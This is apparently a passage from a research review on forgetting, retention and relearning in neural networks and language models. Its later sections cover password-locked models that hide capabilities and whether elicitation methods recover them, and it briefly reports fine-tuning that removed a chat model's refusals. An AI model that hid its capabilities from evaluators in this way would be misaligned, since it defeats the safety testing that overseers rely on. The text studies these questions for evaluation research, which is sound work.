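Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that this kind of recovery is to be expected in linear networks, where each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The network first learns two sets of associations (inputs paired with the outputs they should produce) perfectly. A random shift, equally likely to point in any direction, then changes the weights. Finally, the network relearns the second set completely. The proof concerns how this relearning affects the network's error on the first set.

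Call the number of weights $n$ and the number of relearned associations $n_2$. The theorem requires that the network have at least as many weights as associations in both sets together. Under this condition, relearning is more likely than not to improve the first set, and the expected improvement for each association in it is

$$\frac{n_2}{n^2}\;E\|x\|^2\;E\|v\|^2,$$

where $E\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of an input and $E\|v\|^2$ that of the shift. The shift causes an expected squared error of $E\|x\|^2E\|v\|^2/n$ per association, so relearning removes a fraction $n_2/n$ of it. The reason is that relearning $n_2$ associations cancels the shift in $n_2$ independent directions of the weight space and leaves it untouched in all the others.

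A network with two weights illustrates the theorem. The weight combinations that give the right output for one association form a straight line. Those for the second association form another line, and the original solution lies where the two lines cross. A random shift of fixed size puts the weights somewhere on a circle around the crossing. Relearning the second association moves them to the nearest point on its line. From most points on the circle, this also brings them closer to the first line, but from two smaller arcs it takes them further away. Averaged over random pairs of associations, the chance of moving closer to the first line is 0.68. As networks get larger, the chance of improvement approaches 1 if the sizes of the two sets of associations remain fixed proportions of the number of weights.

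The condition on the number of weights also helps to exclude an uninteresting explanation. If the two sets followed a common rule, and each contained many more examples than the network had weights, the network would learn the rule from either set alone, so learning one would help with the other. Here the network has so many spare weights that learning the second set doesn't determine its outputs on the first. Stone and Jupp also proved that if the network learns new associations instead of relearning old ones, the expected improvement is no greater and is generally smaller. New associations cancel the shift in as many directions, but they also change the weights to fit outputs unrelated to the original solution.

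### Random shifts and decay in a two-weight example

*Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) models forgetting as decay, in which every weight shrinks by the same proportion, instead of as a random shift. With only this change, relearning some associations makes the others worse on average, which is the opposite of the result for random shifts.

A linear unit with two weights is enough to see why. Let it learn the inputs

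$$x_1=\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2},\qquad x_2=(1,0),$$

with target outputs $d_1$ and $d_2$. The output for $x_2$ is simply the first weight, while the output for $x_1$ is the sum of both weights divided by $\sqrt2$.

Suppose first that a random shift adds $v_1$ to the first weight and $v_2$ to the second, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent with mean zero and variance $q$. The output for $x_1$ is then off by $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$, and its expected squared error is $(q+q)/2=q$. Relearning $x_2$ restores the first weight, which removes $v_1$ but not $v_2$. The output for $x_1$ is now off by $v_2/\sqrt2$, so relearning $x_2$ has halved its expected squared error to $q/2$.

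Now suppose that both weights decay to a fraction $r$ of their old values. The output for $x_1$ falls short by $(1-r)d_1$. To relearn $x_2$, the unit has to raise its first weight by $(1-r)d_2$, which also raises the output for $x_1$ by $(1-r)d_2/\sqrt2$. If the targets are independent, average zero and have the same variance $D$, the expected squared error on $x_1$ goes from $(1-r)^2D$ to

$$E\left[(1-r)^2\left(d_1-\frac{d_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2\right]=(1-r)^2\left(D+\frac D2\right)=\frac32\,(1-r)^2D.$$

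Relearning $x_2$ has raised the error on $x_1$ by half. Stone and Jupp's general formulas give the same two answers.

The two cases differ in whether the errors have a common cause. After a random shift, the displaced first weight contributes to the errors on both inputs, so fixing one error tends to fix the other. After decay, each output falls short in proportion to its target, so if the targets are unrelated, so are the shortfalls on $x_1$ and $x_2$. Relearning can still help if the targets are related. With $d_1=d_2=1$, relearning $x_2$ removes more than 90% of the error on $x_1$, but with $d_1=1$ and $d_2=-1$ it nearly triples that error.

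For larger networks, Stone and Jupp proved that the expected harm grows with $(1-r)^2$ and that the probability of harm approaches 1 under mild conditions. In simulations, they retrained networks with 100 weights on 50 of 100 associations. The error on the other 50 rose roughly as predicted, by about $(1-r)^2$ per association, which is about as much as the decay had caused.

It is risky to treat an absence of recovery as evidence of erasure, because relearning $x_2$ raises the expected error on $x_1$ by half whether a unit's weights have decayed to 90% of their original values or to zero. A unit at 90% has lost very little, since multiplying both weights by 1/0.9 would restore it exactly, while a unit at zero is identical to one that starts from zero and has never learned anything.

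An improvement can also be misleading. If the unit starts with random weights of variance $q$ and is never taught $x_1$, learning $x_2$ changes its expected error on $x_1$ from $q+D$ to $(q+3D)/2$, which is lower whenever the starting weights vary more than the targets do. This is shrinkage again, because a moderate first weight has replaced a highly variable one. Improvement on unpractised material should therefore be compared with a control that was never trained on that material, just as fast relearning should.

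Forgetting in practice can combine shrinkage and disturbance of a network's weights. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) mathematically analyzes an unlearning method that trains a model on random answers to the material it is meant to forget. The resulting model differs from one retrained without that material by a shrinkage that comes from weight decay and a disturbance that comes from the random answers. The disturbance is more likely to point in some directions than others, and it does more damage to retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones.

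### Forgetting that reverses during new training

When a network trains on new material, the direction of its weight updates can change as learning proceeds. In *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021) studied this in a single-layer linear network that learns one task and then another. Their analysis suggests that such a network often shows what they call overshoot, in which performance on the old task collapses but may become reasonably good again as the network continues to train on the new task alone.

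Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a similar pattern for factual knowledge and worked out a mechanism. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on biographies of fictitious people. For each attribute, such as employer or birthplace, they split the possible answers into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. After the transformer had learned both groups perfectly, they trained it only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half.

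Recall of group A collapsed, partly returned and then slowly declined, although the new training contained no facts about group A. When the new people had answers from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing. The recovery suggests that much of the collapse was spurious forgetting, in which performance falls because the model loses access to knowledge it still has.

**Keys with a shared part.** To explain the pattern, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller model in which each fact links a key to an answer. The key is a list of numbers that represents what the question is about:

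$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is a direction that all keys share, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of each key is shared. In the biographies, the shared part comes from the similar wording of questions about the same attribute, such as birthplace. A first layer of weights turns the key into another list of numbers, the hidden state. The model then rescales every hidden state to the same length. Transformers also contain this step, called normalization. A second layer turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

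**The common shift.** When the model learns a new fact, the update moves the hidden state of every key that overlaps with the new one. The specific parts are random and barely overlap, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$. To a good approximation, every old hidden state $h_a$ therefore moves in the same way:

$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta_B.$$

The dot means rate of change. For each new fact, there is a direction in which changing the hidden state increases the error fastest, and $\bar\delta_B$ is the average of these directions over the new facts. If all the new answers lie in one half, the directions have a lot in common, because fitting each new fact requires higher scores in that half. If the answers come from both halves, this shared part largely cancels out in the average.

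The shift favors every answer in group B's half, so answers from that half outscore the correct answers for group A. At its lowest point, the small model recalled only 17% of group A's facts. But for 93% of the group's facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half, so the model had retained most of the facts.

**Normalization withdraws the shift.** Because all hidden states end up the same length, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Early on, this helps the model with the new facts, since the individual parts of their hidden states confidently point to wrong answers. After the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift drowns out the right answers instead, and further training reduces it. Palit and colleagues derived an equation for its size $s$:

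$$\dot s=\alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\left(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}-s\,\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}\right)}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

In this equation, $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state and $\sigma$ is the size of the individual part. The two margins, $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}$ and $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$, measure how strongly the shared and individual parts favour the correct new answers over what the model currently predicts. The shared margin starts out positive but soon drops to almost zero, because the shift can move predictions into the right half but can't distinguish between the answers within it. From then on, the shift grows while the individual margin is negative and shrinks once it turns positive.

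Without normalization, the equation reduces to $\dot s=\alpha\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}$, which has no term to reverse the shift. In simulations without normalization, the model never recovered group A's facts. Even with normalization, recovery is incomplete because the reversing term shrinks as the model stops making errors on the new facts, and because the second layer keeps a separate bias towards the new answers.

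**Slow erosion of individual facts.** The specific parts of two keys overlap a little by chance, so each new fact also shifts each old hidden state slightly differently. No term in the equations reverses these shifts, and they accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors, so this damage is much closer to erasure. When the small model got one of group A's facts wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

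In this model, practising some old facts counteracts the shift that all of them share but does little for damage specific to each one. When Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of group A's 128 facts into the new training, the lowest accuracy on the other 112 rose from 17% to 50%, but final accuracy on them rose only from 54% to 62%. Hinton and Plaut's kind of recovery, in which practice on some items restores others, would therefore reveal little about how well the unpractised items had survived in a network damaged mainly by erosion.

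### Tests in transformers and a pretrained language model

In the biography transformer, recall of group A fell to 12%, while 86% of the correct answers still ranked first within their half. Palit and colleagues then measured how the score of every possible answer had changed since fine-tuning began, averaged this change over everyone in group A for each attribute, and subtracted the average from the scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The result is strong evidence of retention, because the correction is the same for every person and so can't contain anyone's birthplace.

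That transformer lacked the feed-forward layers that language models normally have. With those layers added, recall fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%. The same correction kept recall at or above 99%.

The theory also predicts that the collapse ends when the model has made enough progress on the new facts, not after a fixed number of updates. Palit and colleagues varied the size of the updates and the number of examples in each. The lowest point came anywhere from update 34 to update 100, but the first transformer had always learned 36–44% of the new facts by then. With fewer new facts, the lowest point came after a larger share of them had been learned, as in the small model. Larger updates deepened the collapse, which the equations don't explain.

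Ordinary pretraining guarantees only one of the conditions that the biographies were designed to meet, normalization. Palit and colleagues therefore also tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly published language model, on 422 facts, of which it knew 87% before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned details or on real products and their manufacturers. The answers they taught didn't overlap with those of the 422 facts.

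When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts fell to 28%, partly recovered, then declined to 38% after 400 updates. When they were about real products, recall fell more gradually, to 55% after 400 updates, and never recovered. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the kind of product being a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model suggests a carmaker. In their account, the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts, so training does not reverse it. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

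They next removed the strongest direction of the change that fine-tuning had made to each block of weights. This direction made up about 15% of that change's squared size.

| New facts | Updates | Old facts recalled after fine-tuning | Old facts recalled after removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
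| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, in the last case from 100% to 66%. The model then recalled 79% of the old facts, compared with 72% when ordinary fine-tuning on products had reached 66% on the new ones. This suggests that the edit did more than undo part of the fine-tuning.

These numbers show that most of the change in the weights left most of the facts usable. They don't show that someone with only the fine-tuned model could recover the old facts, because finding the strongest direction of change requires the original weights. The unaided recovery with the invented people is better evidence of retention, because that training used nothing from the original model.

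### How far the simplified models carry over

The theory shows that the return of unpractised items can reveal retention, but that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on how the forgetting happened. People who test a published model often don't know how it happened. They may not be able to infer it from how much the model's weights changed, since *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model's resistance to relearning after unlearning depends on which weights moved, not just how far.

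Stone and Jupp's formula shouldn't be used to predict the size of the effect in a language model. For a linear network with a billion weights, it implies that relearning 1,000 facts removes about a millionth of the error on the other facts. The formula assumes that inputs point in random directions, but questions put to a language model have much in common. In Hinton and Plaut's calculation, overlap between inputs was enough to keep the effect large however long the inputs became. Stone and Jupp also warned that their results may have limited application to some nonlinear networks, and all modern language models are nonlinear.

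Palit and colleagues' account is closer to real training, but they describe their small model as deliberately extreme. They expect the collapse to occur more generally than the recovery, which is likely to be weaker on real data. Their evidence from ordinary pretraining comes from a single model with about a billion weights, which is small by current standards.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, then on a version with some of the rules deleted. The longer this second stage lasted, the more updates the network needed to start using the deleted rules again. The paper's explanation is that continued fine-tuning makes the rules less and less probable, and retraining has to undo all of that suppression. If so, savings can shrink even while the rules remain stored, which limits the use of relearning time as a measure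 of retention.

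## Experiments that teach a fact and then train over it

In the most direct experiments on forgetting, researchers teach a network some material, A, train it on other material, B, test it on A, and then measure how much training it needs to relearn A. As Zhou notes, evaluations usually stop at the test, which can reveal forgetting but not savings. Unlike someone testing a published model, researchers using this design know exactly what the network learned and when, and they can repeat the experiment without first teaching the network A.

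### Catastrophic interference and the first savings experiments

In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums that involve the number one, such as 1 + 3, and then trained it only on sums that involve two. One pass through the twos lowered its score on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second pass lowered it to 30%. The network could learn all the sums when they were mixed together, so it had enough capacity. McCloskey and Cohen doubted that networks which forget like this could model human learning, in which new material almost never wipes out old material completely.

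Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment and added the fourth step in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989). After five passes through the twos, their network got an average of 2.8 of the 16 ones right. After 40 passes, they retrained it on the ones mixed with sums involving three, which it had never seen. Over the first 25 passes of retraining, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones. If the twos had erased the ones, both sets should have been equally new to the network. New networks trained on ones and threes together from the start learned neither set more easily, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the result.

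Three passes of retraining raised the score on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network did about as well on the threes for the first five passes. The savings appeared only over the longer period. A control network that had learned only the twos would also have helped to show whether practice on the twos made either the ones or the threes easier to learn than the other.

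Hetherington and Seidenberg blamed the severe forgetting on training in strict blocks. When they phased new sums in while phasing old ones out, the network still got 91% of the ones right 35 passes after it had last practised them. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, found that this result did not directly carry over to a network that learned to reproduce random patterns. Overlapping stages did hardly better than strict blocks in that network, while practising a few randomly chosen old patterns along with each new one worked well. When the network learned ten patterns one at a time with no practice on old ones, it reproduced the early ones worse than it had before any training, so a test score of this kind can't measure how much is left in the weights.

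Later work has confirmed that the amount of forgetting depends heavily on how the later training is done. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, slowed learning on the weights that mattered most to old tasks, and their networks stayed good at tasks they had not been trained on for a long time. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning causes much less forgetting if a model with enough capacity also trains on text like that of its pretraining, which it can generate itself. Most of the models studied had at most 46 million weights.

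In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), Davidson and Mozer measured relearning over many repetitions. They trained an ordinary image-recognition network on ten yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a picture contains a red object. Each stage added one task and lasted until the network reached 95% accuracy on the new task and all the earlier ones. The training needed to bring an old task back to 95% fell with each repetition, roughly following a power law. New tasks also became quicker to learn from the third one on, so part of this fall probably reflects general practice with such pictures.

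Davidson and Mozer trained the old and new tasks together, so they also made copies of the network and trained them on the new task alone. The more often the network had practised an old task, the more slowly its accuracy on that task declined. Learning the second task interfered strongly with the first, but later tasks did not cause comparable interference. The basic design, with only one A and one B, may therefore show more forgetting than a longer sequence would.

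### Fine-tuned models that keep what they fail to show

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, suggested that fine-tuning skews how a model interprets prompts, so that it tends to treat a prompt as an instance of a task it was fine-tuned on, even when the user wants something else. According to O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, the 2024 paper's main result was that seemingly lost abilities came back when the prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuning can't have erased them.

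Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named the phenomenon in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* and tested it on facts that a model could not have inferred. They pretrained a language model on statements about 100,000 fictitious people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, and finally to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates of this last stage, accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%, and it later rose to only about 20%.

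To test whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues copied it at different points in training and fine-tuned each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people. They then tested the copies on the other half. A model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero, because one fictitious person's birthday provides no information about another's. Copies taken during the first 150 updates on the new people scored nearly 100%, and those taken at the end still scored 96%.

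This is strong evidence that the model had kept most of the facts. It also fits the account by Palit and colleagues, in which new training shifts many old facts together, so practice on some can bring back others. The missing 4% may be real loss. In Zheng and colleagues' own explanation, performance depends on both underlying knowledge and task alignment, their term for the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed during the last stage raised its final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

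They also described a chat model that stopped refusing harmful requests after a short fine-tuning run. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought its refusal rate from 0% back to about 99%. This is harder to interpret than the birthday result, because refusing is a simple pattern that ten examples might be enough to teach from scratch.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for surviving knowledge without any retraining. They taught a small language model twenty invented facts one after another. When the training for each fact consisted of the same sentence repeated in two formats, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts at the end. With 24 varied examples for each fact, it could answer 46%. A further experiment showed that what mattered was how they taught the later facts. Teaching the later facts through varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier one by about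 38 percentage points, while varying the examples for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. (Repeating one sentence also changed the weights more, which may account for some of this.)

In 54 cases, the model had been taught a fact by repetition but answered every question about it wrongly at the end. O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability that the model gave to a sentence stating the fact. In the median case, 69% of the increase produced by the original teaching remained. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from facts taught later. The newer facts often seem to have interfered with older ones that the model had partly kept. But training on many sentences of similar form could also raise the log-probability of such sentences in general, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the forgotten facts could be recovered.

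The result can also depend on the test, because testing only a network's own output can miss an ability it still has. In the grammar experiment of *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, the network soon stopped producing sequences that followed the deleted rules. But for orders of magnitude more updates, it could still interpret such sequences in its input well enough to predict what came next.

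### Zhou's three histories

Zhou used invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", to try to find out what makes relearning faster. The 576 facts were of six kinds, each with eight possible answers. Zhou excluded any fact whose intended answer the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already ranked first. Zhou used 384 of the facts to settle the procedure and kept the other 192 for the main results.

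The model went through one of three histories with each fact before training on the common stream of new facts:

| History | Examples of what the model saw |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium. |
| Control | Myrorak has a certain registry code. Dalooq's element is zoridium. |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium. |

Each fact appeared in every training history across separate runs, so easy facts could not favor one history over another.

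The control rules out familiarity with the odd words as the sole explanation for faster relearning, but the control models never practiced completing a statement about Myrorak's element. That practice could help a model learn any answer to the question faster. Models with the wrong-answer history had the same practice without seeing the right answer, so if practice alone speeds up relearning, they should learn the right answer faster than the control models.

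Instead of only marking answers as right or wrong, Zhou measured how strongly the model favored the right answer over the seven alternatives. If $p$ is the right answer's share of the total probability that the model gives to all eight, its log-odds are

$$L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A value of zero means that the right answer is as probable as the other seven together. Relearning should raise $L$, and Zhou recorded how far it had risen above its starting value after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. If $\bar g$ is the average of these five gains, the savings are

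$$S=\bar g_{\text{learned}}-\bar g_{\text{control}}.$$

The model that had once learned the fact had an advantage over the control that averaged 0.177 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Three runs with different random choices gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and each run's 95% confidence interval excluded zero. An advantage of this size multiplies the odds by about 1.19, so if the two models started level and the control had reached a probability of 50%, the other model would be at about 54%. The advantage was largest in the first few updates and had nearly vanished by the sixteenth.

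Models with the wrong-answer history did no better than the control on average (a difference of −0.002 nats), and no run showed a clear advantage. Practice with the question therefore doesn't seem to explain the savings. This doesn't prove that practice has no effect, because these models also had to overcome a competing answer, which might have held them back about as much as practice helped them. For future work, Zhou suggests a better control in which the model would see the question without consistently learning any one answer to it.

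Zhou counted the updates needed for the right answer to reach a probability of 90%. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning the separate set of never-seen facts. This figure is less certain than the log-odds result because it compares different sets of facts and one of the three runs had an interval that included zero.

### Partial forgetting and the head start

Zhou started the relearning after 100 updates on the stream of new facts, when the learned group was still 0.38–0.43 nats ahead of the control. This lead is larger than the savings, and it is itself evidence of retention, since the control had the same training apart from the link. But the lead is a problem for the claim that relearning reveals something the model's current answers do not.

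Subtracting each group's starting level doesn't fully solve this problem, because the size of a model's gain may depend on its starting level. Before any training on the new facts, the measured savings were −4.89 nats because the learned group already knew the facts and had little left to gain, while the control gained far more. Later in the stream, a smaller lead for the learned group could distort the result in either direction.

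Zhou adjusted for the head start in two ways. The first was to fit a line relating each fact's savings to its head start and use it to estimate the savings at a head start of zero. These estimates were positive in every run. The second was to compare gains in the two groups at matching starting levels, which gave savings of 0.22–0.26 nats, more than without the adjustment. Both methods can be wrong if few facts in the two groups start at the same level, and neither can correct for differences that the starting test didn't detect. The 18% figure still includes the head start, because a model that begins closer to 90% needs fewer updates to get there. It is suitable for estimating how many updates it takes to reteach a fact, but it doesn't isolate hidden knowledge.

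Zhou also tried to produce deeper forgetting by training on wrong answers with larger updates. This reduced the lead to about 0.09 nats but ruined the model's ability to predict text, so any savings measured then would have been meaningless. Between 50 and 250 updates on the ordinary stream, the lead shrank and then partly recovered, while the savings stayed at about 0.18–0.21 nats. Over that range, how much the model seemed to have forgotten poorly predicted how quickly it would relearn.

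These results all come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one training method and three runs. The facts were also invented and recently taught, and a model may store such facts differently from facts it learned in pretraining.

### Savings after near-total loss

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found savings after a much deeper loss, though for a whole language rather than single facts. They trained speech-recognition models on one language and then abruptly switched them to another, as happens to children adopted abroad. After 4,000 updates on French, one model first trained on German predicted the next piece of German text with 25.9% accuracy. Its accuracy was 25.4% when the part of the model that writes text received shuffled input instead of the processed speech, so the model was getting almost nothing from the German sounds.

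Even so, models relearned their lost first language 14% faster than models that had never learned it. They also kept an advantage over models that had first learned a related language, which suggests that early practice with similar sounds doesn't fully explain the faster relearning.

The accuracy figures may overstate the loss. Plantinga and colleagues measured it by joining the part of the model that processes sound, which was still changing, to a saved copy of the part that had originally written German text. The two parts could stop working together even if the first still held useful information about German. The surviving information was mainly in the earliest sound-processing layers, and replacing those layers with ones from a model without that history removed a significant part of the advantage.

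### What the savings say about storage

In Zhou's experiment, each relearning run kept only the weights from earlier training, and the learned and control groups differed in whether the model had ever seen the link between name and answer. Faster relearning must therefore come from a difference that seeing this link left in the weights. The wrong-answer history also provides some evidence that the model had not merely become quicker to learn any answer.

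The form of the difference is unknown, and Zhou doesn't identify where or how the model stores it. The weights might hold a weakened version of the fact, which a suitable prompt or edit could bring out, or the earlier training might have left them in a state from which the fact is easier to learn, without storing anything that could produce the answer. Relearning would be faster in either case.

Finding no savings would also be ambiguous. Models with the wrong-answer history needed slightly more updates than the control. The difference was about 5% of the number of updates needed for first learning, and it was within the noise in some runs. If a competing answer does slow relearning, the slowdown could cancel the savings from a fact that is still stored. This could easily happen in practice, because later training often teaches new answers to old questions, as when a company gets a new chief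 executive.

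## Experiments on whether prompting and further training reveal a capability or teach it

When a new prompt or a short round of fine-tuning makes a model succeed at a task it used to fail, researchers usually can't independently check whether it already had the capability. If the model still fails, they can't tell whether the method was inadequate or the model lacks the capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding capabilities in models and then testing whether the usual methods could bring them out.

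### How password-locked models work

A password-locked model does a task well only when its prompt contains a certain password. Otherwise it does about as badly as a much weaker model. To make one, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to imitate a strong model's answers when the password appeared before and after a problem, and a smaller, weaker model's answers when the password was missing.

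On most tasks, the strong answers came from a fine-tuned copy of the model being locked, so that model was clearly capable of answers of that quality. The weak model had first trained on the strong model's answers, which ensured that its own answers were at least real attempts.

The four main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing, so a model couldn't pass the test by memorizing answers from the unlocking stage. They tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, and used the password only to measure each model's actual ability.

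### What good and bad demonstrations recovered

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of the recovered ability must already have been in the weights.

MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a full written solution and easier to memorize. Choosing one of four options conveys at most two bits. A few hundred such answers are still far too few to teach a model the biology or history it needs for questions it hasn't seen.

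On code critiques, performance stayed well below what the password gave, probably because the strong model had learned to write critiques through reinforcement learning, which worked better than imitating the reference critiques used as demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from the strong model, fine-tuning got very close to the ceiling on every task. So a method can fall short because its examples steer the model towards a worse way of doing the task, even though the better way is still in the weights.

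Poor demonstrations are a bigger problem in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, another fairly weak model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their full ability, and training on more of these answers did not help. Evaluators face this problem whenever a model's hidden abilities exceed those of anyone who could write demonstrations for it. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from tests like Anthropic's 2024 tests of its Claude 3 model for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

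As a check, they fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, which the locked models were already imitating. This slightly raised the number of correct answers on two of the four tasks. The weak model's answers are very unlikely to have taught the locked models to do better, so perhaps the lock weakened slightly just because the weights changed, much as training on unrelated material can restore supposedly unlearned abilities.

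### How unlocking spread

Demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. In mathematics, examples from a single branch or difficulty level worked as well as examples from the whole range. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, and fine-tuning it on one unlocked the other. Mathematics solutions don't teach programming, so this is good evidence that the model had retained the locked capability. On MMLU, how well unlocking generalized varied by subject.

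When each domain had its own password, demonstrations from one domain usually still unlocked the others. However, these locks were less reliable to begin with. The models did somewhat better than they should have without a password and somewhat worse with one, particularly where the domains were hard to tell apart.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model may represent being right in general more prominently than being right about biology. If so, fine-tuning reverses a general tendency to answer badly rather than undoing the locks one at a time. However, demonstrations from a domain that the locking data had not covered were not very effective at removing the locks, because the lock had spread to that domain too.

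### Unlocking with rewards, and deeper locks

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for cases where nobody can write good demonstrations but a program can check whether an answer is right. In one, expert iteration, the model answers a batch of problems, trains on the best of its own answers, and repeats with the next batch.

This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critiques, as long as the answers the model imitated weren't too bad. It worked less well in mathematics, where the weak model was so poor that the locked model rarely came across a correct solution to learn from. Models locked to produce random text did not improve at all. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail completely on a model that would succeed immediately if given the password. Combining reinforcement learning with mediocre demonstrations often led to high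 performance in fewer steps.

Fine-tuning may only shallowly lock a capability learned in pretraining. To test how much this mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to short strings of digits. Some first learned the task and were then locked by fine-tuning, while others were trained on password-dependent answers from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent, though still not many.

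These results may overstate how well elicitation works. The models were specially trained to produce the strong behavior, which could make it easier to elicit than a capability picked up incidentally in pretraining. A password is also a much simpler condition than whatever hides a capability in an ordinary model. In addition, locked models can only show whether a method misses a capability the model has. Testing whether the method would also teach a capability the model lacked requires a control model that was never trained on it.

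### Counting the information that fine-tuning supplies

In less clear-cut cases, it would help to know how much information about a task the model took from its new training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to count it. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the right answer. An answer to which it gave a probability of 1/16 costs four bits, because 16 is 2⁴. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

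$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$th training answer just before the model learns from it, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the training answers are random, the expected result is zero, because memorizing them doesn't help with anything else.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 4 bits per answer and end at 0.1. One drops to 0.1 after a single example, so its excess description length is 3.9 bits, however many examples follow. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its excess description length is about 1,950 bits. The two models could have the same accuracy before and after training, even though the first got almost everything it needed from its existing weights.

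*Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models and reports that a few bits in a single example are often enough for a model to reach much of its best performance, if it already has the capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how much of the model can change. Training as few as 10–100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning could close. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters can hold about as much information as 200 characters of plain text.

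A low count is evidence of elicitation only if it is small compared with what learning the capability from scratch would require, which is often unknown. Some things, such as a simple habit of refusing, may take very little teaching. Donoway and colleagues warn that models quickly learn the format of the answers, which looks like a burst of learning at the start. They recommend scoring only the part of each output that contains the answer. The count also depends on the training procedure, so it is comparable only between models trained in the same way.

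Sometimes a better test of the unmodified model shows whether it already had the capability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The small model's score on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of problems on which it repeated itself until it ran out of space fell from 93% to 33%.

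But with its long "thinking" mode off, its default, the original model already scored 44–52% with the same amount of space. The edit seems to have removed an obstacle rather than added mathematical ability. When Astra edited a Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### Prompts as reminders and prompts as lessons

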